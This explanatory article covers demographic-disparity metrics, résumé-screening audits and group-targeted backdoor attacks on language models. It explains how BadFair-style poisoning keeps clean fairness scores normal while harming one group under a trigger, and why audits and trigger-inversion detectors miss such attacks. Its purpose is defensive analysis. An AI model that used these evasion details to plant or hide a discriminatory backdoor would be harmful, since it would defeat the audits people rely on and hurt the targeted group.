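# Debiasing language models when a backdoor is present

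## What demographic disparities, debiasing and backdoors are

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text. Employers, online platforms and many others use such models to sort comments, summarise documents and screen job applications. In each of these tasks, the model may treat people differently according to sex, race, religion or some other group trait. Such a difference is a demographic disparity, and debiasing is the usual name for any method meant to reduce it.

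A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The planted behaviour can itself be a demographic disparity, so that the model treats groups alike in ordinary use but unequally when the trigger is present. Whether ordinary debiasing helps against such a model depends on what one measures and on which inputs.

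### Measuring a disparity

A standard formulation comes from Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, who surveyed the field. They take some outcome measure M, compute it for each social group (a part of the population that shares an identity trait), and require that no two groups differ by more than a small tolerance ε:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

What a disparity measures depends almost entirely on the choice of M. If M is the share of inputs that the model gets right, the result is an accuracy gap, which suits tasks with known correct answers, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. If M is the share of people who get the favourable outcome, rightly or wrongly, the criterion is statistical parity. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, write it as a difference between two probabilities, which should equal zero. They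 also give a related measure, disparate impact, which divides one probability by the other.

A model can satisfy statistical parity and still be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose there are 100 applicants from each of two groups, 50 of them qualified in each group, and a model passes 50 from each. In group A it passes exactly the 50 qualified people, but in group B it passes 40 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones. The pass rates are equal, so statistical parity holds, but accuracy is 100% for group A and 80% for group B, a gap of 20 points. A claim that some method "halved the bias" therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric M it refers to.

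Free text has no single correct answer and often no favourable outcome, so researchers generate many passages about each group and count how often a stereotype appears, using a word list or a second model that classifies text. Any errors in the list or classifier carry over into the resulting stereotype rate. Gallegos and colleagues also describe measures that compare the model's internal vectors or word probabilities instead of its finished text, but these need deeper access to the model.

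Researchers can collect data for any of these measures with paired prompts, which are two inputs that differ only in the group named (one surname for another, "he" for "she"). They then compare the model's answers. Gallegos and colleagues call a model invariant if the two answers match under the chosen comparison. Since the rest of the input is the same, a gap across many such pairs cannot come from a difference in, say, qualifications.

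### Where debiasing methods act

Gallegos and colleagues sort debiasing methods by whether they apply before training, during training, while the model generates text, or afterwards. Another survey, *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), uses the same four stages. For a model with a backdoor, sorting methods by the part of the system they act on is more useful, because the planted behaviour is also in a specific part.

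Some debiasing methods act during training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). They add, drop or reweight examples, or change the training objective, so that the model's weights shift towards equal treatment. Others act on internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes from its input, and remove or weaken the part that encodes group membership. Prompt methods add an instruction or other text to the user's input without changing the model. Output methods change word probabilities while the model writes, or check the finished text and block or rewrite it.

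Gallegos and colleagues call the result of any debiasing method "debiased", regardless of how well the method worked.

### How large the disparities are in 2026

The clearest recent figures on demographic disparities come from résumé screening. Labour economists have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model read 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone screen.

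GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes only to the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named one in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in every other pair, so the gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing many models at once.

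The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured White or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
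| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in post-training, the stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models predates 2024. The newest is from April 2026, so the figures do not cover the stronger systems released since.

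Older systems could be much more lopsided. In tests that Brookings described, three earlier models preferred White-associated names in 85.1% of cases, although that figure measures how often one group came out ahead, not by how much.

Two smaller audits from 2026 found that name effects are now slight. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste in four models that read 210 résumés, although the order of the résumés significantly affected a model's choice when it compared two side by side. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias in three current models by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about culture fit, but found only very small race and gender effects. The one open-weight model among them (one whose weights anyone can download) did react to a few explicit signals of minority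 status.

Whether a model favors men or women can depend on the outcome measured. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which selected women for callbacks more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

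The comparison in the salary study is not clean, because the male résumés also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, that effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Keita and colleagues also counted adjectives in the recommendations that the models wrote, which is a kind of stereotype rate. The models used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness in response to the female versions, but the difference largely followed the wording planted in the résumés.

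An audit of group averages could well miss some disparities too. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, collected nearly one million résumé summaries from four models and found negligible average differences between groups in length and tone. The sentence assessing the candidate's fit did vary with the name, mostly in rare extreme cases, but no group consistently fared worse. Some of this variation may be general instability. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that rank résumés can react about as strongly to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones.

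On ordinary inputs, a recent model may have a callback gap of a point or two, or none that an audit can detect, which leaves a debiasing method little to reduce. The larger worry is a disparity that appears only on inputs such audits don't include.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

Poisoning means adding or altering training data or retrieved documents so that a system learns or repeats what an attacker wants. Poisoning can create a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe a backdoor as malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, and note that typical evaluations can therefore miss it. The condition that triggers the behaviour may be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or, in models that accept images, an image pattern.

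An attacker can compromise a language model system in three main ways. The first is to poison the training data. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and they often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. The second is to tamper with a finished model and share it for download, so that anyone who builds on its weights may inherit the backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on attackers who have this sort of access to the model itself. The third is to poison the stored documents that many systems look up before they answer. Wang and colleagues showed that this can make the answers more biased without changing the model's weights.

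In earlier backdoor experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models train on so much text that even a small percentage would be an impractical number of documents to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

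The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for a 13-billion-parameter model. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, and *SilentCall* (2026) reports it again, from 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that operates software tools. A developer therefore cannot rely on more clean data to dilute a fixed amount of poison.

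Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. In the experiments on pretraining (the first and longest training stage, which uses general text), the behaviours were producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Both are very different from misjudging only one religious group, and the study does not report how many documents it would take to produce such selective behaviour.

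A backdoor is also not necessarily permanent. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that such a backdoor can survive in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that it persists more strongly in the larger ones.

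### The clean gap and the triggered gap

Once a model may contain a backdoor, a single fairness figure is no longer enough. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), in *BadFair*, built a backdoor that harms one demographic group, the target group, and leaves the non-target groups largely alone. They compute the accuracy gap twice on the same model, on clean inputs (those without the trigger) and on triggered inputs (those with it):

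clean gap = |accuracy for the target group − accuracy for the non-target group|, on clean inputs

triggered gap = |accuracy for the target group − accuracy for the non-target group|, on triggered inputs

Papers label these CBias and PBias. The same subtraction works for callback rates, stereotype rates or any other stated outcome. The attack success rate instead measures the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Xue and colleagues report it separately for the target and non-target groups.

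An attack can have a high success rate and still produce a small triggered gap. Suppose a trigger makes a model label 98 of every 100 toxic comments harmless, whichever group they mention. The triggered gap on those comments is zero because the success rate is the same for every group. A large gap needs a high success rate for the target group and a much lower one for the rest. A defence could therefore shrink the gap just by making the attack succeed more often on comments about other groups, so one has to read the gap together with the success rates.

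Developers usually judge a debiasing method by its effect on clean inputs. It is unclear whether a method that lowers the clean gap also lowers the triggered gap. It might if the planted behaviour relies on internal features that the method changes. But the triggered gap might also stay the same, because a disparity that doesn't appear on clean inputs gives the method no error to correct.

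## How a trigger can harm one group while fairness tests look normal

Xue and colleagues built BadFair to show that a text classifier can pass fairness tests and still discriminate when a trigger is present. In their main setting, the classifier labels online comments as toxic or harmless. It receives only the text, so a comment's "group" is the group it is about. The target group is Jewish people, and the attacker wants comments about them to be labeled harmless. When the trigger is present, the classifier misses most abuse of Jewish people but still catches most abuse of other religious groups.

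The attacker can alter part of the training data but cannot access the model or influence how the developer trains it. In the main experiments, the attacker altered 15% of the data, which is a large share. When the attacker altered only 1%, the gap with the trigger present was still 22.6 points.

### Why most backdoors harm every group alike

A model learns an ordinary backdoor from training examples that contain the trigger and have the attacker's chosen label. The simplest rule that fits those examples is "if the trigger is there, give this label". That rule doesn't depend on group, so the model applies it to everyone.

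Poisoning only the examples about one group does little to confine the damage to that group. When Xue and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of triggered inputs about the target group and 97.4% of those about other groups, and the triggered gap was 1.5 points. The training data contained no triggered comments about other groups, so nothing in it contradicted the simple rule of responding to the trigger regardless of group.

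The trigger's effect becomes specific to one group when the training data also includes examples where the trigger appears with other groups and has no effect. A rule based on the trigger alone now makes mistakes in training, so the model does better by relying on the combination of trigger and group. Adding these examples cut the attack's success rate on the other groups from 97.4% to 24.4%. It also lowered the rate on the target group, to 79.5%, because the two sets of examples train opposite responses to the trigger. With a more carefully chosen trigger, the rates were 91.1% for the target group and 21.8% for the rest.

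Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, write the same difference as two training objectives. The ordinary one rewards the correct answer on clean inputs and the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. The group-conditional one splits the second part, so that triggered inputs from the target group get the attacker's answer and triggered inputs from everyone else get the correct one. (They work with models that take both images and text, in which the triggered gap from BadFair shrank a good deal under later training.)

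Xue and colleagues state the attacker's aims as three quantities to maximise:

utility = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[f(x) = y], summed over all inputs in D

effectiveness = (1/|Gₜ|) · Σ 1[f(x ⊕ τ) = y*], summed over the target group Gₜ

discrimination = (1/|Gₙ|) · Σ 1[f(x ⊕ τ) = y], summed over the non-target group Gₙ

Here f is the backdoored model, x an input, y its correct label, y* the label the attacker wants, and x ⊕ τ the input with the trigger τ added. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Utility is accuracy on clean inputs. Effectiveness is the attack success rate on the target group, and discrimination is the model's accuracy on the other groups when the trigger is present.

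None of the three includes the clean gap. High clean accuracy usually keeps this gap small, but it can still be large if the target group is small. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the data and the backdoor lowers overall accuracy by 0.9 points. If the whole loss fell on that group, its accuracy would drop by 9 points, and an ordinary audit would show it. Luo and Shu address this by making a near-zero clean gap an explicit aim of the attacker.

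### The measured gaps

For comparison, Xue and colleagues ran two older attacks on the same data and model. The data was Jigsaw, a large public set of online comments, and the model was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that developers often fine-tune as a classifier.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) introduced RIPPLES, an ordinary backdoor that does not target a particular group. In every toxicity test in that paper, it flipped the model's label on nearly all triggered inputs. SBPA has no trigger. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues designed it in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) to make a model misclassify unaltered inputs from one subpopulation.

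| Attack on RoBERTa | Accuracy on clean inputs | Clean gap | Success on target group | Success on other groups | Triggered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 2.67 | – | – | – |
| SBPA | 71.2% | 75.8 | – | – | – |
| RIPPLES | 88.7% | 3.87 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.15 | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues call their attack extremely stealthy, and it is in the sense that nobody has to tamper with an input for it to work. But a developer who breaks accuracy down by group will immediately find a gap of 75.8 points on clean inputs. RIPPLES, by contrast, ruins the classifier for everyone when the trigger appears.

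The clean gap is larger for RIPPLES (3.87) than for BadFair (3.15), so a buyer comparing these two backdoored models on an ordinary fairness test would choose BadFair, the one that discriminates when the trigger is present.

The triggered gap of 45.5 points is smaller than the 69.3-point difference between the two success rates, probably because some comments are harmless. For those comments, the attacker's label is correct, so the attack does not reduce accuracy.

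Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models and three datasets. The gap on clean inputs rose by less than one point in all nine combinations, while the gap on triggered inputs ranged from 42.8 to 79.3 points. The largest model was Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta.

| Llama-3-8B on | Target group | Clean gap without backdoor | Clean gap with backdoor | Success on target group | Success on other groups | Triggered gap |
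|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | Jewish people | 1.97 | 2.11 | 95.6% | 22.0% | 42.8 |
| Twitter-EEC (sentiment) | Women | 2.06 | 2.38 | 84.1% | 24.3% | 55.9 |
| AgNews (news topic) | Asia | 0.32 | 0.88 | 95.3% | 9.2% | 76.5 |

The AgNews row is weaker evidence of demographic harm than the size of the effect suggests, because the "group" is news items containing a word from a list of Asian countries, leaders, places and events. The attack makes the model classify these items as sports.

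Because of Llama's size, Xue and colleagues trained only its classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a label, and left the rest as Meta had released it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a backdoor inside a large model's own weights would look like, though it does suggest that the released model already represented both the trigger and the group clearly enough for a small layer to combine them. The experiment also used Llama only as a classifier. Xue and colleagues list this restriction to classification among their limitations and expect that results for text generation might differ.

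In an appendix, they check whether other fairness measures would expose the backdoor on clean inputs. The statistical parity difference rose from 14.3 points to 18.5. The equal opportunity difference, which compares groups only on inputs whose correct label is the positive class, rose from 7.43 to 8.21. For SBPA, these two differences were 35.2 and 57.9.

Xue and colleagues call the BadFair values similar to those of the clean model. That description fits equal opportunity but slightly understates the change in statistical parity, which rose by nearly a third, from 14.3 to 18.5. Someone who downloads only the finished classifier can't detect this increase, because they have no clean version of the same model to compare it with.

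### What a fairness audit would record

Suppose an auditor tests the backdoored RoBERTa model on a large batch of real comments, and a share q of them happens to contain the trigger, the same share in each group. Each group's measured accuracy is then a weighted average:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × triggered accuracy

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives the gap the auditor records:

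measured gap = (1 − q) × 3.15 + q × 45.5

This holds if both gaps point the same way, that is, if the group with the lower clean accuracy is also the group the trigger harms. Xue and colleagues report only the gaps' absolute values, so their directions are unknown. If the gaps point in opposite directions, the second term offsets the first.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Measured gap, same direction | Measured gap, opposite directions |
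|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 0.1% | 3.19 | 3.10 |
| 1% | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 7.39 | 1.72 |

At q = 1%, a disparity of 45.5 points changes the audit result by less than half a point. In the opposite-direction case, this change makes the model appear slightly fairer than it is on clean inputs, and at q = 6.5% the measured gap would be zero.

A half-point difference is also well within sampling error. With 1,000 comments from each group and accuracy near 88%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. To distinguish a gap of 3.57 points from one of 3.15 with any confidence, the auditor would need more than 45,000 comments per group and would already have to know that 3.15 was the right baseline.

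The test data may well contain no trigger. If a fraction q of inputs carry the trigger and an auditor draws n inputs at random, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The Jigsaw test set in these experiments has 9,732 comments. If one comment in 10,000 carried the trigger, a random sample of that size would contain no triggered comments 38% of the time. At one in a million, that rises to 99%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input, an auditor needs about 3/q inputs, which is three million comments at a rate of one in a million.

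One triggered comment wouldn't reveal much, because the model already mislabels 11.6% of clean comments. One more error on an abusive comment about Jewish people would look like any other mistake.

The attacker also has a large say in q. A trigger that nobody writes by accident has a q of practically zero in ordinary data, and the attacker can add it to a comment whenever it is useful. Paired prompts, in which only the group changes, don't get round this. The auditor writes the rest of the prompt, so the trigger is absent from every pair, and a million pairs are no better than a thousand. (Some triggers are common, of course. If the trigger were a dialect, many users would set it off just by writing as they normally do.)

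### Why debiasing on the same data has little to work with

Many debiasing methods that act during training add a fairness penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × measured gap

λ sets how heavily the gap counts. If the developer computes the gap from data like the auditor's, the clean gap again has weight 1 − q and the triggered gap has weight q. At q = 0.1%, reducing the clean gap by one point lowers the penalty 999 times as much as reducing the triggered gap by one point. At q = 0, changing the triggered gap doesn't affect the penalty.

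Training can even reduce the penalty to zero without changing the triggered gap. If q = 1% and both gaps initially point the same way, the clean gap only has to move from 3.15 points in that direction to 0.46 points in the opposite direction, because 0.99 × 0.46 cancels 0.01 × 45.5. The developer would then report that the model is perfectly fair, even though the triggered gap is still 45.5 points.

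Methods that reweight or add training examples have the same problem, because they mostly adjust clean inputs when the data is mostly clean.

Triggered examples could still have a large effect despite their small weight. A model that is confidently wrong on a triggered example has a high task loss on it, so each such example can change the model's parameters more than a typical one does. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters in poisoning, rather than their share of the dataset. The same could hold in reverse, so that a few hundred triggered comments with correct labels undo much of the damage even in a very large dataset. This is speculation, because the BadFair experiments did not include any debiasing.

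In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that makes an abuse classifier flag harmless posts from or about a minority group as abusive. They note that many methods exist for reducing bias in such classifiers, but that nobody had studied how well those methods work under attack.

Debiasing could still work on triggered inputs under some conditions, most obviously if the debiasing data contains them. *AutoDebias* (2025) gives some evidence of this from text-to-image models. It generates images from a set of prompts, uses a vision-language model to spot biases in them, and then trains the image model to remove those biases. Its benchmark has 17 scenarios with planted biases, each triggered by a combination of everyday words such as occupations and actions. In the published examples, the bias is gone after more than 500 training steps, but the prompts in those examples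 contained the trigger words. The result shows that debiasing can remove a planted disparity when it is run on inputs that contain the trigger. It is only an analogy for text classifiers, and it doesn't show how a developer would find those inputs.

Alternatively, the backdoor may use some of the same internal mechanisms as the model's ordinary behaviour. A group-conditional backdoor depends on information about which group a text concerns. If debiasing on clean inputs erased that information from the model's internal representation, the trigger could no longer target one group. The gap between groups on triggered inputs would shrink, but perhaps only because the attack now worked on every group.

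The backdoor might also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Clean data would then contain some of these inputs, and debiasing would have the model's errors on them to correct.

### Searching for the trigger

Auditing and debiasing would be much easier if the defender knew the trigger. The auditor could add it to every test comment and measure the triggered gap, and the developer could include triggered examples in the debiasing data. Trigger inversion methods try to recover the trigger from the model.

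Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, set out the basic procedure. The defender has the model and a small set of clean examples, but no triggered ones. For each label y*, the defender searches for a short string t that pushes all the examples to that label when added to them. Formally, the search minimises

inversion loss(t, y*) = average over clean examples x of L(f(x ⊕ t), y*)

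where L is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model confidently outputs y*. In a clean model no short string should manage this, so the lowest achievable loss stays fairly high. In a backdoored model the trigger manages it easily. If the loss for some label falls below a threshold, the defender declares the model backdoored.

Searching for the trigger is hard because words are discrete and there are too many combinations to try. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how PICCOLO replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, then adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent. PICCOLO also uses the observation that backdoored models react unusually sharply to the few words in their trigger. DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, likewise starts from a blend of all possible tokens (words or pieces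 of words). It gradually forces the blend towards a single real token, and backs up when the search gets stuck. Both methods have a solid record on ordinary backdoors. PICCOLO was tested on 3,839 models and DBS on about 1,700.

Xue and colleagues tested the two detectors on 50 clean and 50 backdoored RoBERTa models for each of three attacks. RIPPLE is closely related to RIPPLES, and the syntactic attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger.

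| Attack | PICCOLO: backdoors found | PICCOLO: false alarms | PICCOLO: accuracy | DBS: backdoors found | DBS: false alarms | DBS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLE | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 99% |
| Syntactic | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 94% | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96% |
| BadFair | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 54% | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 58% |

Since half the models were clean, a detector that cleared every model would have scored 50%. An alarm from either detector is still worth taking seriously, because most alarms were correct. But a model being cleared is almost no evidence that it is clean. Of the 92 models PICCOLO cleared, 44 (48%) had the backdoor, compared with 50% of all the models tested.

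A search for the trigger can find the correct string and still give it a poor score, mostly because the inversion loss is an average over the defender's clean examples. Those examples concern a mix of groups, and the true trigger flips only some of them. BadFair's trigger succeeds on 91.1% of toxic examples about the target group and 21.8% of those about other groups. If half of the toxic examples are about the target group, the trigger flips about 56% of them (0.5 × 91.1% + 0.5 × 21.8%). If only a quarter are, it flips 39%. An ordinary backdoor's trigger flips 98% whatever the mix.

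*CLIBE* (2024) raises a related objection about triggers that are not fixed words, such as sentence structures. Whether PICCOLO or DBS catches one depends heavily on which clean examples the defender draws, because a given string flips the model's predictions on only certain subsets of them. This makes the good scores on the syntactic attack look less reliable than they do in the table. A defender who knew the right subset could search on that alone, which also suggests a remedy for BadFair.

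Xue and colleagues tried that remedy by changing PICCOLO to search within each group separately, so that the average no longer mixes groups. The modified version classified 14 of 20 models correctly (70%). That is an improvement, but guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, so the test is too small to show how large the improvement is. The defender must also guess which attribute the attacker chose. Splitting the examples by religion will not reveal a backdoor aimed at women, and splitting by many attributes at once leaves few examples in each subgroup, especially with only 20 clean examples per class, as in the original test.

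*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests trigger inversion on newer models, again used as classifiers. On Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, PICCOLO found at most one in ten backdoored models in each test, even though these were ordinary backdoors. DBS found between two and five in ten, but also wrongly flagged nine of the ten clean models. The paper's own method found nine or ten in ten, wrongly flagged one clean model, and usually recovered the actual trigger.

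Its main idea is to discount words that are naturally associated with a label. In a sentiment classifier, words of high praise push any review towards "positive", with or without a backdoor, so the search tends to find them instead of the real trigger. Li and colleagues therefore penalise any candidate string that moves the model's internal representation towards those of ordinary examples of that label.

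This removes one source of confusion, but the score still averages over all the clean examples from other classes, regardless of group. Li and colleagues did not test a trigger that works on only one group. In a two-class task with confident predictions, the average margin would be roughly 2s − 1, where s is the share of examples the trigger flips. For the BadFair trigger and an even mix of groups, s is 0.56 and the margin would be about 0.13. Li and colleagues set their alarm threshold at 0.9, which a trigger would reach only by flipping about 95% of the examples. Running the method separately for each group might help, as it did with PICCOLO, but the version that recovers triggers already takes about 23 hours for one 0.6-billion-parameter model. It also requires a fixed list of one-token answers. Extending it to free text is, in their words, "a much more ambitious goal".

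### When the trigger itself names the group

In BadFair, the trigger and the group are separate, and the harm occurs when both are present. Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) combine the two in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*. They train sentiment classifiers on movie reviews to associate praise of a male actor with a negative verdict. The trigger is a short phrase of such praise, so it names the gender the attack is meant to harm.

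With at least 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack made BERT and RoBERTa label every triggered positive review as negative in tests on two datasets. Both models are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their ordinary accuracy on the larger dataset fell by at most about one percentage point. The attack worked just as well against an older type of neural network on one dataset but had no effect on it on the other.

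Yavuz and Gursoy then tested whether the models had learned a bias or only memorised a phrase by replacing the key adjective with a synonym that had never appeared in the poisoned text. For four trigger adjectives at 5% poisoning, the attack's success rate on BERT using the unseen synonym was 0% for two of them, 21% for another and 100% for the last. When software paraphrased the triggered reviews, success on BERT and RoBERTa mostly fell to between 1% and 42%. Nearly all the reported success rates are multiples of 1/33, so the test sets for these figures probably held only about 33 reviews.

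Their evidence does not establish their conclusion that the attack injects gender bias, because they report no comparison with praise of female actors. A model that marks down a review for praising any performer in those terms would produce the same numbers. This may be part of what happened, since when Xue and colleagues poisoned only one group's examples, the attack spread beyond that group.

The missing comparison is easy to make for this kind of backdoor. An auditor who swaps "he" for "she" in reviews that praise actors would see any gap between the two versions. Because the trigger is ordinary language, a thorough set of paired prompts might well include it.

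Debiasing has a better chance here for the same reason, but it could also backfire. A common method copies each training example with the genders swapped and keeps the label. If the poisoned data labels praise of male actors as negative, the copies would label praise of actresses as negative too. The classifier would then mark down both, which would close the gap between men and women.

### Exploiting a bias that nobody planted

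Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe an attack that needs no poisoning. They call it a backdoor, but it plants nothing, so it falls outside the definition used so far. It also targets image classifiers, so it is at best an analogy for language models. If an attack relies on existing bias, removing that bias ought to stop it, so this seems to be a case that debiasing should handle well.

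The attack targets a publicly available filter that labels images as safe or unsafe for work. The attacker can only submit images and read the scores. A search program tries overlays (patterns of brightness, colour and distortion) and keeps those that make the filter respond differently to different groups of faces. With a good overlay, the filter's "safe" and "unsafe" outputs indicate a demographic trait, so the attacker can use the filter to sort people by that trait.

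In three runs, the resulting tool distinguished Black faces from white ones with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was only 64% to 66% for gender and for age (25 and under versus older). Each search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries. The attack lost at most 2.1 points under small shifts, blurring, recompression and brightness changes, which a filter's owner might apply to incoming images.

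Cerreta and Costa discuss debiasing as a countermeasure but did not test it. They expect it to help if the bias comes from an imbalance in the training data, and to be largely ineffective if the bias is built into the task. In 12 runs on ethnicity, every overlay made the filter classify white faces as "unsafe". This favours the imbalance explanation, because the filter's training data may have paired white people with unsafe images more often, but they say it isn't enough to establish that.

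Their other experiment points to the second reading. They took a classifier trained only to read handwritten digits and used the same kind of search to make it distinguish the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. The classifier responds to the letters' different shapes and has no bias for or against any letter in the usual sense.

Faces differ in brightness and colour, and an image classifier responds to those too. The attack requires only a consistent difference in scores between groups once the overlay is on, so it can probably work on a filter that treats all groups equally on ordinary photographs. Debiasing that equalises error rates on ordinary photographs would leave that difference in place. To remove it, the filter's scores would have to carry no information about race under any overlay an attacker might find, which is a far stronger requirement than any of the fairness measures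 above.

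## Debiasing by further training, and whether a planted disparity survives it

A backdoor sits in a model's weights, and further training changes those weights. Debiasing by further training could therefore remove a planted disparity even if the developer has no idea that it is there. It could also leave the disparity untouched, because the training examples rarely contain the trigger. (Some fine-tuning methods, such as CROW, aim to remove backdoors of any kind, which is a different task from debiasing.)

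### Swapping the groups in the training data

The simplest method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of the training examples with the groups swapped and the labels kept. Each label then occurs equally often with either group, so the group word no longer helps the model predict the label.

Debiasing by further training has uneven results. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two benchmarks that test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives. A score of 50 means no preference. On CrowS-Pairs, data augmentation lowered the gender score of Meta's Llama-2 from 60.3 to 58.3 but raised its race score from 67.6 to 71.4, further from 50. StereoSet showed the same pattern. The word swaps used in data augmentation probably suit gender better because English has neat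 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", but nothing as tidy for race.

Swapping might disrupt a backdoor if the poisoned examples are still in the training data. Suppose BadFair's data includes 100 triggered abusive comments about the target group, falsely labelled harmless, and 300 about other groups, correctly labelled toxic. After swapping, each group has 400 triggered comments, 100 with the false label and 300 with the correct one. The group no longer predicts the label, so the model minimizes its errors by labelling all of them toxic, and the attack fails. If 300 labels were false and 100 correct, swapping would still close the gap between groups, but the model would label triggered abuse about any group harmless.

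That result comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment. Swapping names would work less well on real abuse, because a conspiracy theory about one religion is still recognizably about that religion after the name changes. A developer who downloads a finished model also doesn't have the poisoned examples to swap.

### Penalising different answers to paired prompts

Lan and colleagues' own method, HEIMAT, needs no labels. A second language model first fills in six sentence templates with everyday situations. The model being debiased continues each sentence, and its most probable next words indicate which people it associates with the situation. HEIMAT then prompts it for related groups and builds sets of prompts that differ only in the person they describe, such as a young woman or a young man who works in a hospital.

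Let p₁, …, pₙ be the model's probabilities for the next word after each of the n prompts in a set, and let p̄ be their average. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

loss = (1/n) · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where p̄ = (1/n) · Σ pⱼ

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. Suppose the model can answer only "nurse" or "doctor", and it gives them 80% and 20% for the woman but 20% and 80% for the man. The average is 50% each, and the loss is about 0.19. The loss would be zero if the model said "nurse" 50% of the time for both, or 90% of the time for both, because it measures only how much the answers differ between the two prompts.

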